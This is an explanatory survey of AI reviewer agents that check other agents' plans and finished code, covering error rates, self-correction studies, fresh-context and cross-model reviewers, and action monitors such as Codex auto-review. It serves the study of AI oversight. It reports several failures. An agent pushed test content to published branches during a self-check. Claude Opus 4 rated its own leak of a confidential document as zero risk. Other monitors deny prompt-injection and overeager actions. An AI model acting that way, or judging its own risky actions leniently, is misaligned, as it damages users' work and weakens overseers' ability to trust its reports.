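# Reviewer Agents That Check AI Plans and Completed Work, and How They Fail

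## What is a reviewer agent, and how are its errors counted?

A reviewer agent is an AI model that checks what another AI agent plans to do or has done. An agent here means a language model that works through a task by using tools, for example to read files or run commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. Researchers have studied reviewer agents mostly in software, where running the program can show whether a review was right.

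Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make an online shop accept discount codes. The agent writes a plan listing which files it will change and in what order. A reviewer reads the plan and comments that it has no step for expired codes. The agent adds one, then edits the code. When the agent finishes, a reviewer compares the result with the request and reports that a function now needs an extra value that one part of the program doesn't supply. The agent fixes this, and the developer reads the change and decides whether to add it to the shop's code.

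Google's coding agent Jules works roughly this way. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic that reads the finished code, flags problems and hands the work back to Jules to revise. The critic can then read the new version and keep flagging problems until it finds none. It never edits the code, and Google's announcement still advises users to review the result themselves. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (Google, 2026) describes a later addition, a secondary agent that checks plans. Before Jules runs any code, this agent critiques and refines every plan that goes ahead without a person's approval. Google credits it with a 9.5% reduction in task failures, but the announcement doesn't explain how Google measured this.

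### The parts of a review

The worker is the agent that does the task, and the fixer is whichever agent changes the work in response to a review. In Jules, the worker fixes its own work after the final check, but a different model can be the fixer. The harness is the software that gives each model its tools and instructions and decides when a check takes place.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways for a harness to organise checking. In its version of independent review, the harness starts a separate model before accepting the work. This reviewer has a fresh context, without the worker's conversation. It is given the task and access to the sandbox, the isolated computer environment where the worker did the task. The reviewer can run its own checks there but doesn't have permission to change the work. It sends comments to the worker,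 which then revises the work.

Designers choose what else the reviewer sees. In some of the runs by Zhang and colleagues, it received only the task and the worker's changes. In others, it also received the trajectory, which is the record of the worker's messages, tool calls and results. A trajectory can show why an odd-looking line is there, but it also includes the worker's own account of how well things went. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) class this account as testimony in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, to distinguish it from evidence that the review process has checked.

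Programmers usually look at a change as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a project's shared code. People and programs can comment on it before anyone accepts it, so many reviewer agents work on pull requests.

A model that starts fresh has no access to what the developer and the worker discussed. It can identify deliberate choices only from documented intent: a specification, plan, task description or design note that the harness passed on. This applies both to plan review, before the worker executes anything, and to completion review, when the finished work awaits acceptance.

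### Verdicts, findings and gates

A judge is a reviewer that returns a verdict. In the simplest set-up in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), a model reads a written requirement and a short program, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the code meets the requirement. Guo and colleagues also let their reviewers answer "uncertain". A critic is a reviewer that returns findings. Each finding describes one problem and may propose a change.

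A single review can contain a verdict, a finding and a proposed fix. In an example from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), Claude Haiku reviewed a small function meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its verdict was to reject the function. Its finding was that the function would never finish when given 35 and 21, because that input led to a call with 14 and 21, and the next call would repeat the same two numbers. A developer can check this by hand. Its proposed fix moved the remainder to the other position. The repaired function returned 7, the right answer, and passed its tests.

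A gate is a point where the harness holds work back until a condition is met, such as a judge's "yes", a passing test or a person's approval. A gate doesn't need a second model. In the "completion gates" of Zhang and colleagues, when the worker tries to finish, the harness reopens the task and prompts the same worker to check again.

A wrong verdict at a gate stops good work, but a wrong finding has no effect until somebody decides to act on it. Deciding which findings to act on, which to drop and which need a person is called triage. If a fixer acts on every finding without question, a wrong one can lead to a bad change, meaning one that leaves the work worse or defeats its purpose. A correct finding can still lead to overreach, where the fixer changes more than the finding called for. Over several rounds, the work may drift until it no longer matches what the change was for.

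### The error table

For a judge, work is either correct or faulty, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. A false rejection is a rejection of correct work, and a false acceptance is an acceptance of faulty work. Farrag measured both in six models that reviewed short Python and Java programs, then projected the rates onto 100 submissions of which 10 are faulty. With a prompt that asks for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the expected counts are these:

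| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 correct programs | 84.7 (right) | 5.3 (false rejections) |
| 10 faulty programs | 0.1 (false acceptances) | 9.9 (right) |

The false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the reviewer rejects (top row), here 5.3 out of 90, or about 6%. The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty programs that it accepts (bottom row), here 0.1 out of 10, or about 1%. Recall is the share of faulty programs that it catches, here 99%. Precision is the share of its rejections that are right (right-hand column), here 9.9 out of 15.2, or about 65%.

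A reviewer that wrongly rejects only 6% of correct programs is therefore wrong in about a third of its rejections. The reason is that correct programs outnumber faulty ones nine to one. If *p* is the share of submissions that are faulty, *r* the recall and *f* the false rejection rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Farrag calculates that, for the same reviewer, 34.7% of rejections are of correct code when 10% of submissions are faulty, and 12.1% when 30% are. By the same formula, only about one rejection in seven is right when 1% are faulty. So precision measured on a test set in which half the programs are broken, as in many benchmarks, will be far higher than a team with mostly sound code would see.

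Recall alone can be just as misleading. Guo and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything catches every fault. They also count "uncertain" answers in the totals, so the shares of faults caught and missed may not add up to 100%.

These rates all depend on knowing which programs are correct. Farrag first judged correctness mainly by the available tests, then checked disputed programs against their written requirements and found real defects in many that had counted as correct. If 10% of submissions were faulty, 59.2% of rejections would be false under the original labels, compared with 34.7% under the corrected ones. The lower figure may make the reviewers look slightly better than they are, because the search for hidden defects concentrated on programs they had rejected.

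A critic's errors are counted by finding rather than by program. Precision is the share of its findings that are correct, and recall is the share of real faults that it finds. A reviewer can do well on verdicts and poorly on findings, because it can reject a faulty program for a false reason. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had twelve models review hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and then checked their explanations. The explanations named the real defect in 94% of the correct rejections. But one model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained only 41% of them.

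The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in this literature. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so their false positive is a buggy program that the model accepted, and their false negative is a correct program that it rejected. Mahmud treats buggy code as the positive class, so a false positive there is a correct design that was rejected. A low false-positive rate can therefore mean either that few buggy programs are accepted or that few correct ones are rejected. The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance", which Mahmud and Farrag both use, avoid this ambiguity.

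### From self-correction to separate critics

The first well-known systems had a language model criticise its own drafts. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, give feedback on it, and use that feedback to revise it, for up to four rounds. This raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, from dialogue to code optimisation, but by at most 0.2 points in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances, so there was little to rewrite. When an outside source flagged wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points.

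*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes down what went wrong. The actor keeps the last few of these notes in memory for its next try. Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, compared with the previous record of 80%, held by GPT-4. Its evaluator often relied on firmer evidence than a model's opinion. For code, it ran unit tests that the agent had written, and on a question-answering benchmark, it compared each answer with the correct one.

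Huang, Chen and colleagues objected to that comparison the same year in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They argued that a method which uses the correct answer to decide when to stop cannot show that a model can correct itself. They reproduced the gains when the correct answers were supplied, but accuracy fell when they were not. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, where the wrong options often look plausible and the request to review seems to have pushed the model towards one of them. In school mathematics, GPT-3.5 mostly kept its answer, but when it changed one, it more often made a correct answer wrong than a wrong answer correct.

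Huang and colleagues also questioned one of Self-Refine's gains. The task was to write text that contains a long list of given concepts, and the feedback prompt stated this requirement more clearly than the original prompt. When they put the full requirement into the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

The models in these experiments are now three years old, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current ones. The paper's distinction between a model reconsidering its own answer and a model receiving outside feedback is still useful, though a separate reviewer does not fit neatly into either category. Huang and colleagues had three copies of one ChatGPT model debate their answers, which gave 83.0% accuracy from nine responses. A majority vote over nine independent answers gave 88.2%. This suggests that a second copy of a model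 can add computation without adding new information.

OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Recall is hard to measure on ordinary code because nobody has a full list of its bugs, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those rankings. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that models had made naturally, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

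The critic also reported non-existent bugs and trivial complaints. It did so much more often than people but less often than an untrained ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". They found a trade-off between precision and recall. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a spurious claim. People who started from CriticGPT's draft and deleted the claims they didn't believe caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

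CriticGPT worked on short code snippets and could not open other files in a project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI later judged CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment and built a reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run code. According to the paper, the new reviewer handled over 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025.

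Having AI check AI-written code is now common. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This may include respondents whose agents only reread their own work, without fresh context or a separate model. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and 52 of the respondents did not complete it. Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Only 22% said their organisations track how many defects get past review and into production, which is the closest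 most teams come to counting false acceptances.

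## Does a separate reviewer find more than an agent checking its own work?

On their own, coding agents rarely check their changes. Zhang and colleagues counted how often seven coding models, working at a command line, ran a recognisable check between edits. Depending on the model, they did so after 6% to 14% of turns that included an edit. Some of a reviewer's benefit may therefore come simply from running the program.

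A separate agent may also find more than a worker that checks its own work harder, because a worker that has misread its task tends to write tests with the same misreading. A reviewer with a fresh context reads the task independently and may try cases the worker didn't. Quilt warns in a blog post on running such reviews that "shared context is shared blind spots".

Refuting a result can also take less work than producing it. A program has to work for every input, but one failing input proves it wrong, so a cheap model may catch an expensive model's mistake. Quilt bases its advice on this difference, drawing on experience rather than measurement.

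A separate reviewer may not find more than an agent checking its own work. The reviewer has to spend effort learning what the worker already knows, and a second copy of the same model may make the same mistake. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, debating copies of ChatGPT did worse than a simple vote.

### Seventeen ways to organise checking

Zhang and colleagues tested their 17 designs on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and roughly 30 from SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench tasks have an agent work at a command line, for example to set up a web server, while SWE-bench tasks have it repair reported bugs in real open-source projects. They planned three runs per model and task, and automatic graders decided whether each task was solved. Without added checking, the seven models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

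The designs differ in who checks and when. In two, the worker gets an instruction at the start to run its finished work and read the output. In three, it gets a reminder during the task, after it has edited files. Eight are completion gates, which send the worker back once. The last four use a separate reviewer. The table shows each group's range of average gains in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of a run without added checking. Costs include the reviewer and the revisions that follow.

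| Who checks, and when | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, told at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Worker, reminded after edits | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Worker, sent back at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 (rejections) | 1.48–1.56 (rejections) |
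| Separate reviewer | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

In the most successful gate, the harness told the worker that "an automated verification pass" had found the task incomplete and that it should keep working. No such pass had taken place, and the worker got the same message whether its work was right or wrong. The version with the largest gains also sent the message when 80% of the time limit had passed and the worker had not yet tried to finish. That version added 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench.

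On SWE-bench, the bluff did nearly as well as the best reviewer, which added 6.6 points. The two differ more clearly in how much extra work they cause. After a bluff rejection on Terminal-Bench, the typical worker took another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model, because the message contained no hint of what was wrong. A reviewer names a defect, so the worker has less to search for.

Part of the saving also comes from prices. The reviewer was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs $1.19 per million output tokens, less than six of the seven workers. Qwen3.7-Max, by comparison, costs $5.37. A team that used its most expensive model as the reviewer would save less, or nothing.

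Self-checking can also damage the work. In one task, the worker had to set up a Git repository that published changes to a website. When Kimi-K2.7-Code was sent back to check its work, it pushed test content to the published branches, left it there and failed the task. The same model had passed in a run without the extra check. The reviewers had instructions to keep their test files in a separate temporary folder.

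### Two defects that reviewers exposed

Under its instructions, the reviewer has to list the task's requirements, giving more weight to the important ones. It then has to test each requirement by running the finished work as a user would, and calculate the expected answer independently. It may approve the work only if a test it ran shows that the work is right. In the standard design, the harness accepts the worker's revised version without another review.

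One task was to translate a program from COBOL, an old business language, to Python so that both versions produced identical files. The worker, Qwen3.7-Max, tested both programs on valid and invalid transactions, and their outputs matched. The reviewer then gave both programs a shortened transaction record, which pushed an account balance below zero. The COBOL program stored balances in a ten-digit field with no room for a sign, so it wrote 1999998820. The Python program wrote −1999998820, and the extra character broke the file's fixed layout. The worker reproduced the mismatch, removed the sign and passed the grader. In a run without a reviewer, the same model declared success after its own comparisons but failed the grader.

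In another task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, to extract dates from log lines that also contained an internet address. Its pattern worked only if the address came before the date. The reviewer tried a line with the date first and got no match. It sent this example to the worker, which passed after several attempts to repair the pattern. Without a reviewer, the same model wrote a pattern that passed all 39 of the model's own final tests but failed the grader.

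In a third run of the same task, MiniMax-M2.5 found this defect without a reviewer. After receiving the false rejection message, it wrote more tests and discovered the problem with the date's position. The gate had given it a reason to continue but, unlike the reviewer, no failing example. The worker was capable of finding the error but had stopped looking.

A correct finding can also come too late. On a task about cancelling parallel jobs, the reviewer confirmed that the program's clean-up code did not finish, but the worker, GLM-5.2, reached its 45-minute limit before fixing the problem. Zhang and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate how a review can help or fail, so the cases are not evidence of how often either happens.

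### What the reviewer should see

The four reviewer designs combine two choices. The first is whether the reviewer sees the trajectory as well as the task and the worker's changes. The second is what it bases its checks on. A task-first reviewer derives its checklist from the task alone. A claim-guided reviewer also goes through the worker's changes and statements, and tries to disprove each assumption or claim of success.

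| Reviewer design | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain |
|---|---|---|
| Changes, claim-guided | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Changes, task-first | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Trajectory, claim-guided | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Trajectory, task-first | +9.5 | +3.9 |

The best design on Terminal-Bench was the worst on SWE-bench. This may be because command-line tasks often involve running services and installed software, which a list of changed files may not show, while a bug fix is mostly contained in the changes. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Including trajectories also made the reviewer 29% to 43% more expensive. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer the task and the changes by default.

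They then tried reviewers on work that is harder to grade automatically. Their VisualBench has 18 tasks, including a brick-breaking game, a simulated sheet of cloth and an interactive chart of sales data. Members of a company data team compared results from the same model with and without added checking, and did not know which was which. The score, called net preference, is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

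On VisualBench, the three self-checking designs scored between −3.2 and +2.7, and every separate reviewer scored higher. The reviewers, all claim-guided, scored +21.2 when they saw only the changes and +13.2 when they saw the trajectory. When they also had to open the result and look at it, those scores rose to +23.8 and +21.6, respectively.

One worker model, Qwen3.8-Max, accounts for much of the reviewers' lead, with net preferences between +71 and +92 when it had a reviewer. Without it, the average falls from +21.2 to about +11 for reviewers that saw only changes, and from +13.2 to about +4 for reviewers that saw trajectories. The other six models still did better with a reviewer that saw only their changes.

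### More reviewers and more rounds

A harness can run reviews in successive rounds, where the reviewer checks the revised work with its earlier checklist still available. It can also have several reviewers check the same version in separate contexts, then send all their objections to the worker together. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on Terminal-Bench with the claim-guided reviewer that sees only the changes. Accuracy without a review was 56.8% in this comparison.

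| Set-up | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two reviewers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One reviewer, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four reviewers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One reviewer, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The first review added 5.9 points, and three more rounds added only 3.4. A panel of four reviewers did nearly as well as four rounds of review and cost 19% less. The reviewers cost about $0.14 per run in both set-ups, so the saving came from the worker, which revised its work once for the whole panel instead of starting again after each round.

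Extra rounds did not help every model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2%, but Kimi-K2.7-Code fell from 60.7% to 58.3%.

### How far the comparison reaches

There are so few tasks that one additional solved run moves a model's score by more than a point, and results for individual models vary widely. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 17.2 points on SWE-bench from the task-first reviewer that saw its changes, but lost 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench with the same design. GLM-5.2 lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench with the task-first reviewer that saw its trajectory.

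On SWE-bench, reviewers gain more than the bluffing gate only because of Kimi's large gains. Without Kimi, the four reviewer designs gain between 1.9 and 4.8 points on average, and the bluffing gate gains 6.7. The evidence that reviewers improve workers' accuracy more than the best self-checking gate is therefore much stronger on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks partly by how often models solved them, to leave room for scores to rise or fall, so the gains may not carry over to the full benchmarks.

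A larger problem for this question is that three things changed together. The reviewers had a fresh context, they used a different model from every worker (Qwen3.7-Plus, which never did the tasks itself), and they had long instructions with a checklist and rules of evidence, while the gates sent a few sentences at most. The study shows that this combination works, but not whether a fresh copy of the worker with the same instructions would have done as well.

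### The same model in a fresh context

Other experiments keep the model fixed and change only the context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench bugs and rate their own patches for correctness. In one condition, the patch appeared in a new conversation, inside a user's message. In the others, the model rated the patch either in the same reply or in its next one, after the user asked for a rating.

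AUROC measures how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. It is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 for ratings given in a new conversation, 0.92 for ratings in the next message and 0.89 for ratings in the same reply. When models rated patches in the same conversation, the ratings rose mainly for their failing patches.

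The bias appeared when a model judged its own work in the conversation that had produced it. The arrangement of the conversation doesn't fully explain this, because AUROC stayed at 0.99 when a model rated another model's patch in the place where its own would have been. In a new conversation, telling a model that it or another model had written a patch usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

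The same bias appeared with risky actions. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

Errors inside a model's reasoning show a similar pattern. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in their own output and from an outside source. Most corrected the outside errors more often, and the average "blind spot" was 64.5%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the label on a claim caused this difference.

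Researchers inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other trials, they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note in the system's memory. This made models more likely to say the claim was wrong in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points when the claim was attributed to the most effective source. GPT-4o identified the error 40% of the time without the repeated claim and 90% of the time when it came from a user, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning had little effect in the one model tested this way, so repetition alone was not enough to produce the improvement.

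However, the final answers barely changed. Models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong step. That may be good enough for a worker, but an error that a reviewer notices and doesn't report is a missed finding. Chen and colleagues used only 30 problems per setting, all chosen because the model had left the inserted error uncorrected, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to errors in general. Models that already reported most errors, such as gpt-oss-20B, which started at 77%, had little to gain.

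These experiments are good evidence that a model judges its own mistakes more strictly in a fresh context, but they don't establish that it will find more of them in a long piece of work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed them either in the conversation that had produced the work or in a new one where it saw only the work.

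Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall into one percentage. The fresh reviews scored 28.6% and the ordinary self-reviews 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The fresh reviewer found slightly fewer of the planted errors (27.1%, compared with 28.3%), but a larger share of its findings were correct. A second self-review in the same conversation scored 21.7%, significantly less than a fresh review. The first version of the paper reported that a fresh review was also clearly better than a single self-review. Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records and finding that the fresh reviewer had come first in only one of three runs.

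The result may be weaker partly because Song planted the errors in separate sessions, so the worker had not made them. The bias that Khullar and colleagues measured was strongest when models judged mistakes they had just made.

Chance is another problem in studies of this size. The fresh reviewer's score fell from 37.2% in the first run to 23.7% in the third. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran two set-ups with identical first-round prompts on the same eight cases, three times each. In the first round, one set-up found the planted defect in 15 of 24 reviews and the other in 20. A second look added three detections in the one and two in the other, and lost none, but both gains were smaller than the first-round gap of five.

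### A different model as the reviewer

A fresh copy of the same model can improve the result by reviewing the worker's draft. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 recent programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw only the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

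| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 wrote the drafts, review by a fresh copy of GPT-5.5 added 12.9 points, compared with 18.1 for review by Claude, so most of the gain didn't depend on using a different model. A different reviewer made Claude's drafts worse, and no combination beat Claude working alone. Xiang and colleagues point out that Claude was the stronger writer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a reviewer's independence from that of its ability. In one case, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had kept the grader from reading the program, rather than repairing a bug.

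This result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a cheap reviewer helped more expensive models, but their reviewer could run the work, and it returned findings instead of a replacement program. The worker can run a failing test to check it, so a test from a weaker model can be just as useful as one from a stronger model, while the quality of a rewrite is limited by the ability of the model that wrote it.

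Some evidence suggests that the best choice of reviewer changes as models improve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from related models and solutions from other model families. Checking across families often helped more, especially compared with self-checking. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own work and more useful for checking other families' work, apparently because models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. This fits Claude's failure to improve its own drafts in the contest problems, although those drafts also contained few errors to find.

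In a second experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gave the same 30 pieces of work to reviewer models from other companies. The best of them, GPT-5.4, scored 32.3%, not significantly better than the 28.6% of a fresh copy of Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, scored 24.0%. Which reviewer did better seemed to depend on the kind of work. On programs, the fresh copy of Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and the fresh copy of Claude scored 24.5%. Song did not test these differences by kind of work for significance.

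The models found partly different errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude shared, on average, 52% of the planted errors that either one found, while a review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 shared 46%. Combined, one review from each model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two from Claude. That was among the better mixed pairs, and those in other runs found as few as 44.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52%, which was too close to the mixed pair's result for Song to tell whether adding GPT-5.4 helped because it differed from Claude or because it was a better reviewer.

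## What can be checked before execution, and what only afterwards?

Most of the reviewers compared so far read finished work. By then the worker has spent time and money, and it may have deleted files or sent emails. A reviewer that reads the plan first can stop a mistake before the worker acts on it, but it sees only a description of what the worker intends to do. In the online shop example, it can notice that the plan has no step for expired discount codes, but checking whether the software handles those codes correctly requires running it.

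### Reviewing a plan

Plan review begins by checking whether the plan has a step for each requirement of the task. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cancel a flight reservation. Its plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was within the last 24 hours. The airline also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already used any of the flights, but no step does this. Each step is fine on its own, so a reviewer can find the gap only by checking the plan against the airline's policy.

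Soteria uses a program rather than a reviewer model for this comparison. A language model translates the policy into logical formulas, people check and correct them, and the worker writes its plan in a small programming language. Dafny, a tool for proving that programs meet their specifications, checks every path through the plan. It also checks that the plan can't reach a point where no next step applies. If a check fails, the worker gets a specific diagnosis and can retry up to eight times. Encoding the airline's policy took 24 formulas and a few hours.

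A reviewer model can check a plan without formulas, but it can miss faults. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), models checked plans for household tasks and flagged actions that were missing or didn't belong. In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of these faults, and 93% of its flags were right. DeepSeek-R1 found 68% but raised no false alarms. Newer models may do better, though a plan for a large software change leaves more unstated than a list of a robot's actions.

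A reviewer can check the order of a plan's steps before execution by working through them one at a time. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) prompts a model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check that they hold, and write down the situation after the action. An action fails the check if it depends on something no earlier step has provided. The model in that paper checks its own plans, but a separate reviewer can follow the same procedure.

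A freeCodeCamp article lists ordering faults in plans, based on experience with Claude Forge, an open-source set of coding and reviewer agents. One task may need the output of a later one, or the second phase may rely on a data model that the first phase never creates. Some plans also call for changes to files that don't exist, which a reviewer can catch only if it can look at the project.

A plan's steps can be in a sensible order and still not fit together. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) had an agent answer questions that take several searches. One question asked for the son of an Italian navigator who had explored a continent's east coast for England. The second step of the agent's plan asked for a person, but the third asked who had explored the east coast of "the region" found in the second. The plan passed automatic checks on its structure, and the searches led to the wrong navigator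 and then to James Cook. A careful reader of the plan could have noticed before execution that the third step needed a region and the second would return a person.

The reviewer also looks for actions that are unsafe or can't be undone, such as deleting data or sending money. It checks whether the plan has the worker find out what it needs to know before taking such an action. Suppose a plan cancels a customer's old flight and then looks for a new one. The airline's rules may allow both steps, but if the new flight is full, the customer has no flight. He and colleagues use this kind of problem to argue against relying only on checks during execution, because by the time a check blocks an action, earlier actions may have left the agent with no way to recover.

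A plan check can also confirm that the plan includes a required follow-up step. In one of Soteria's benchmarks, agents had to read each file back after writing it. A check on individual actions can block a write, but it can't make the agent read the file afterwards.

A plan should also state how to tell whether the work succeeded. Claude Forge's plan reviewer asks whether a wrong program could pass the plan's own checks. For example, "Login handles errors properly" is open to interpretation, but a test can check whether a request with an invalid login token gets a 401 response, the standard web code for missing or invalid credentials. The reviewer also looks for instructions with two valid readings, because the worker may follow one and a later reviewer may judge the work by the other.

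Some plan reviewers ask for more certainty than a plan can give. Afoud and Wu tried a judge that rejected all five plans, typically because the plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting couldn't satisfy the judge. The system then answered four of the five questions correctly without a plan. The rejections did no harm because the plans were poor. Only one of the study's 12 runs that followed a plan gave the right answer. Five questions and one small model are too few to show how often judges make this objection, but a reviewer can avoid it by asking how the worker will check each result when it arrives.

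### Checking each action before it runs

A worker may deviate from a sound plan. He et al. tested two models on 50 airline tasks, adding one part of Soteria at a time. The table shows how many times each model broke a rule and the share of tasks it completed without breaking any.

| Set-up | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Clean completions, GPT-5.4-mini | Clean completions, Gemini 3 Flash |
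|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 | 44% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 | 46% | 32% |
| Verified plan with reusable parts | 12 | 22 | 50% | 38% |
| The same, with a check on every tool call | 0 | 0 | 60% | 62% |

Verifying the plan removed only three violations for each model. With reusable parts, 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed verification, so most of the remaining violations probably happened because the worker departed from its plan.

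The zeros in the last row follow from the design, because the monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule and the researchers counted violations of the same rules. Gemini's completion rate is more informative, because it was 62% both with and without the monitor, even though well over a third of the tasks finished without the monitor included a violation. He et al. attribute the unchanged rate to the plan, which shows the worker another way to continue after a call is blocked.

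Soteria's monitor needs formal rules, which most everyday computer work doesn't have. OpenAI instead uses a reviewer model to check actions before they run. Its coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands. Anything else, such as a network request, needs the user's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Codex agent that makes this decision in the user's place. It considers the user's request, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. It should block actions that could cause serious or lasting harm, such as deleting data, exposing passwords or weakening security settings, but it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

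In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Each denial includes a reason, which Codex can use to look for a safer way to do the task. It found one after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If the reviewer keeps denying actions, the harness ends the run. Overall, Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often than when users approved actions by hand.

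OpenAI measured approvals on its own staff's use of Codex, and safety mostly on invented cases, because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| All actions that could go ahead, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Overeager actions that the reviewer denied | 90.3% |
| Prompt-injection attacks that the reviewer denied | 99.3% |
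| Hard cases from MonitoringBench in which it would have denied at least one action | 96.1% |

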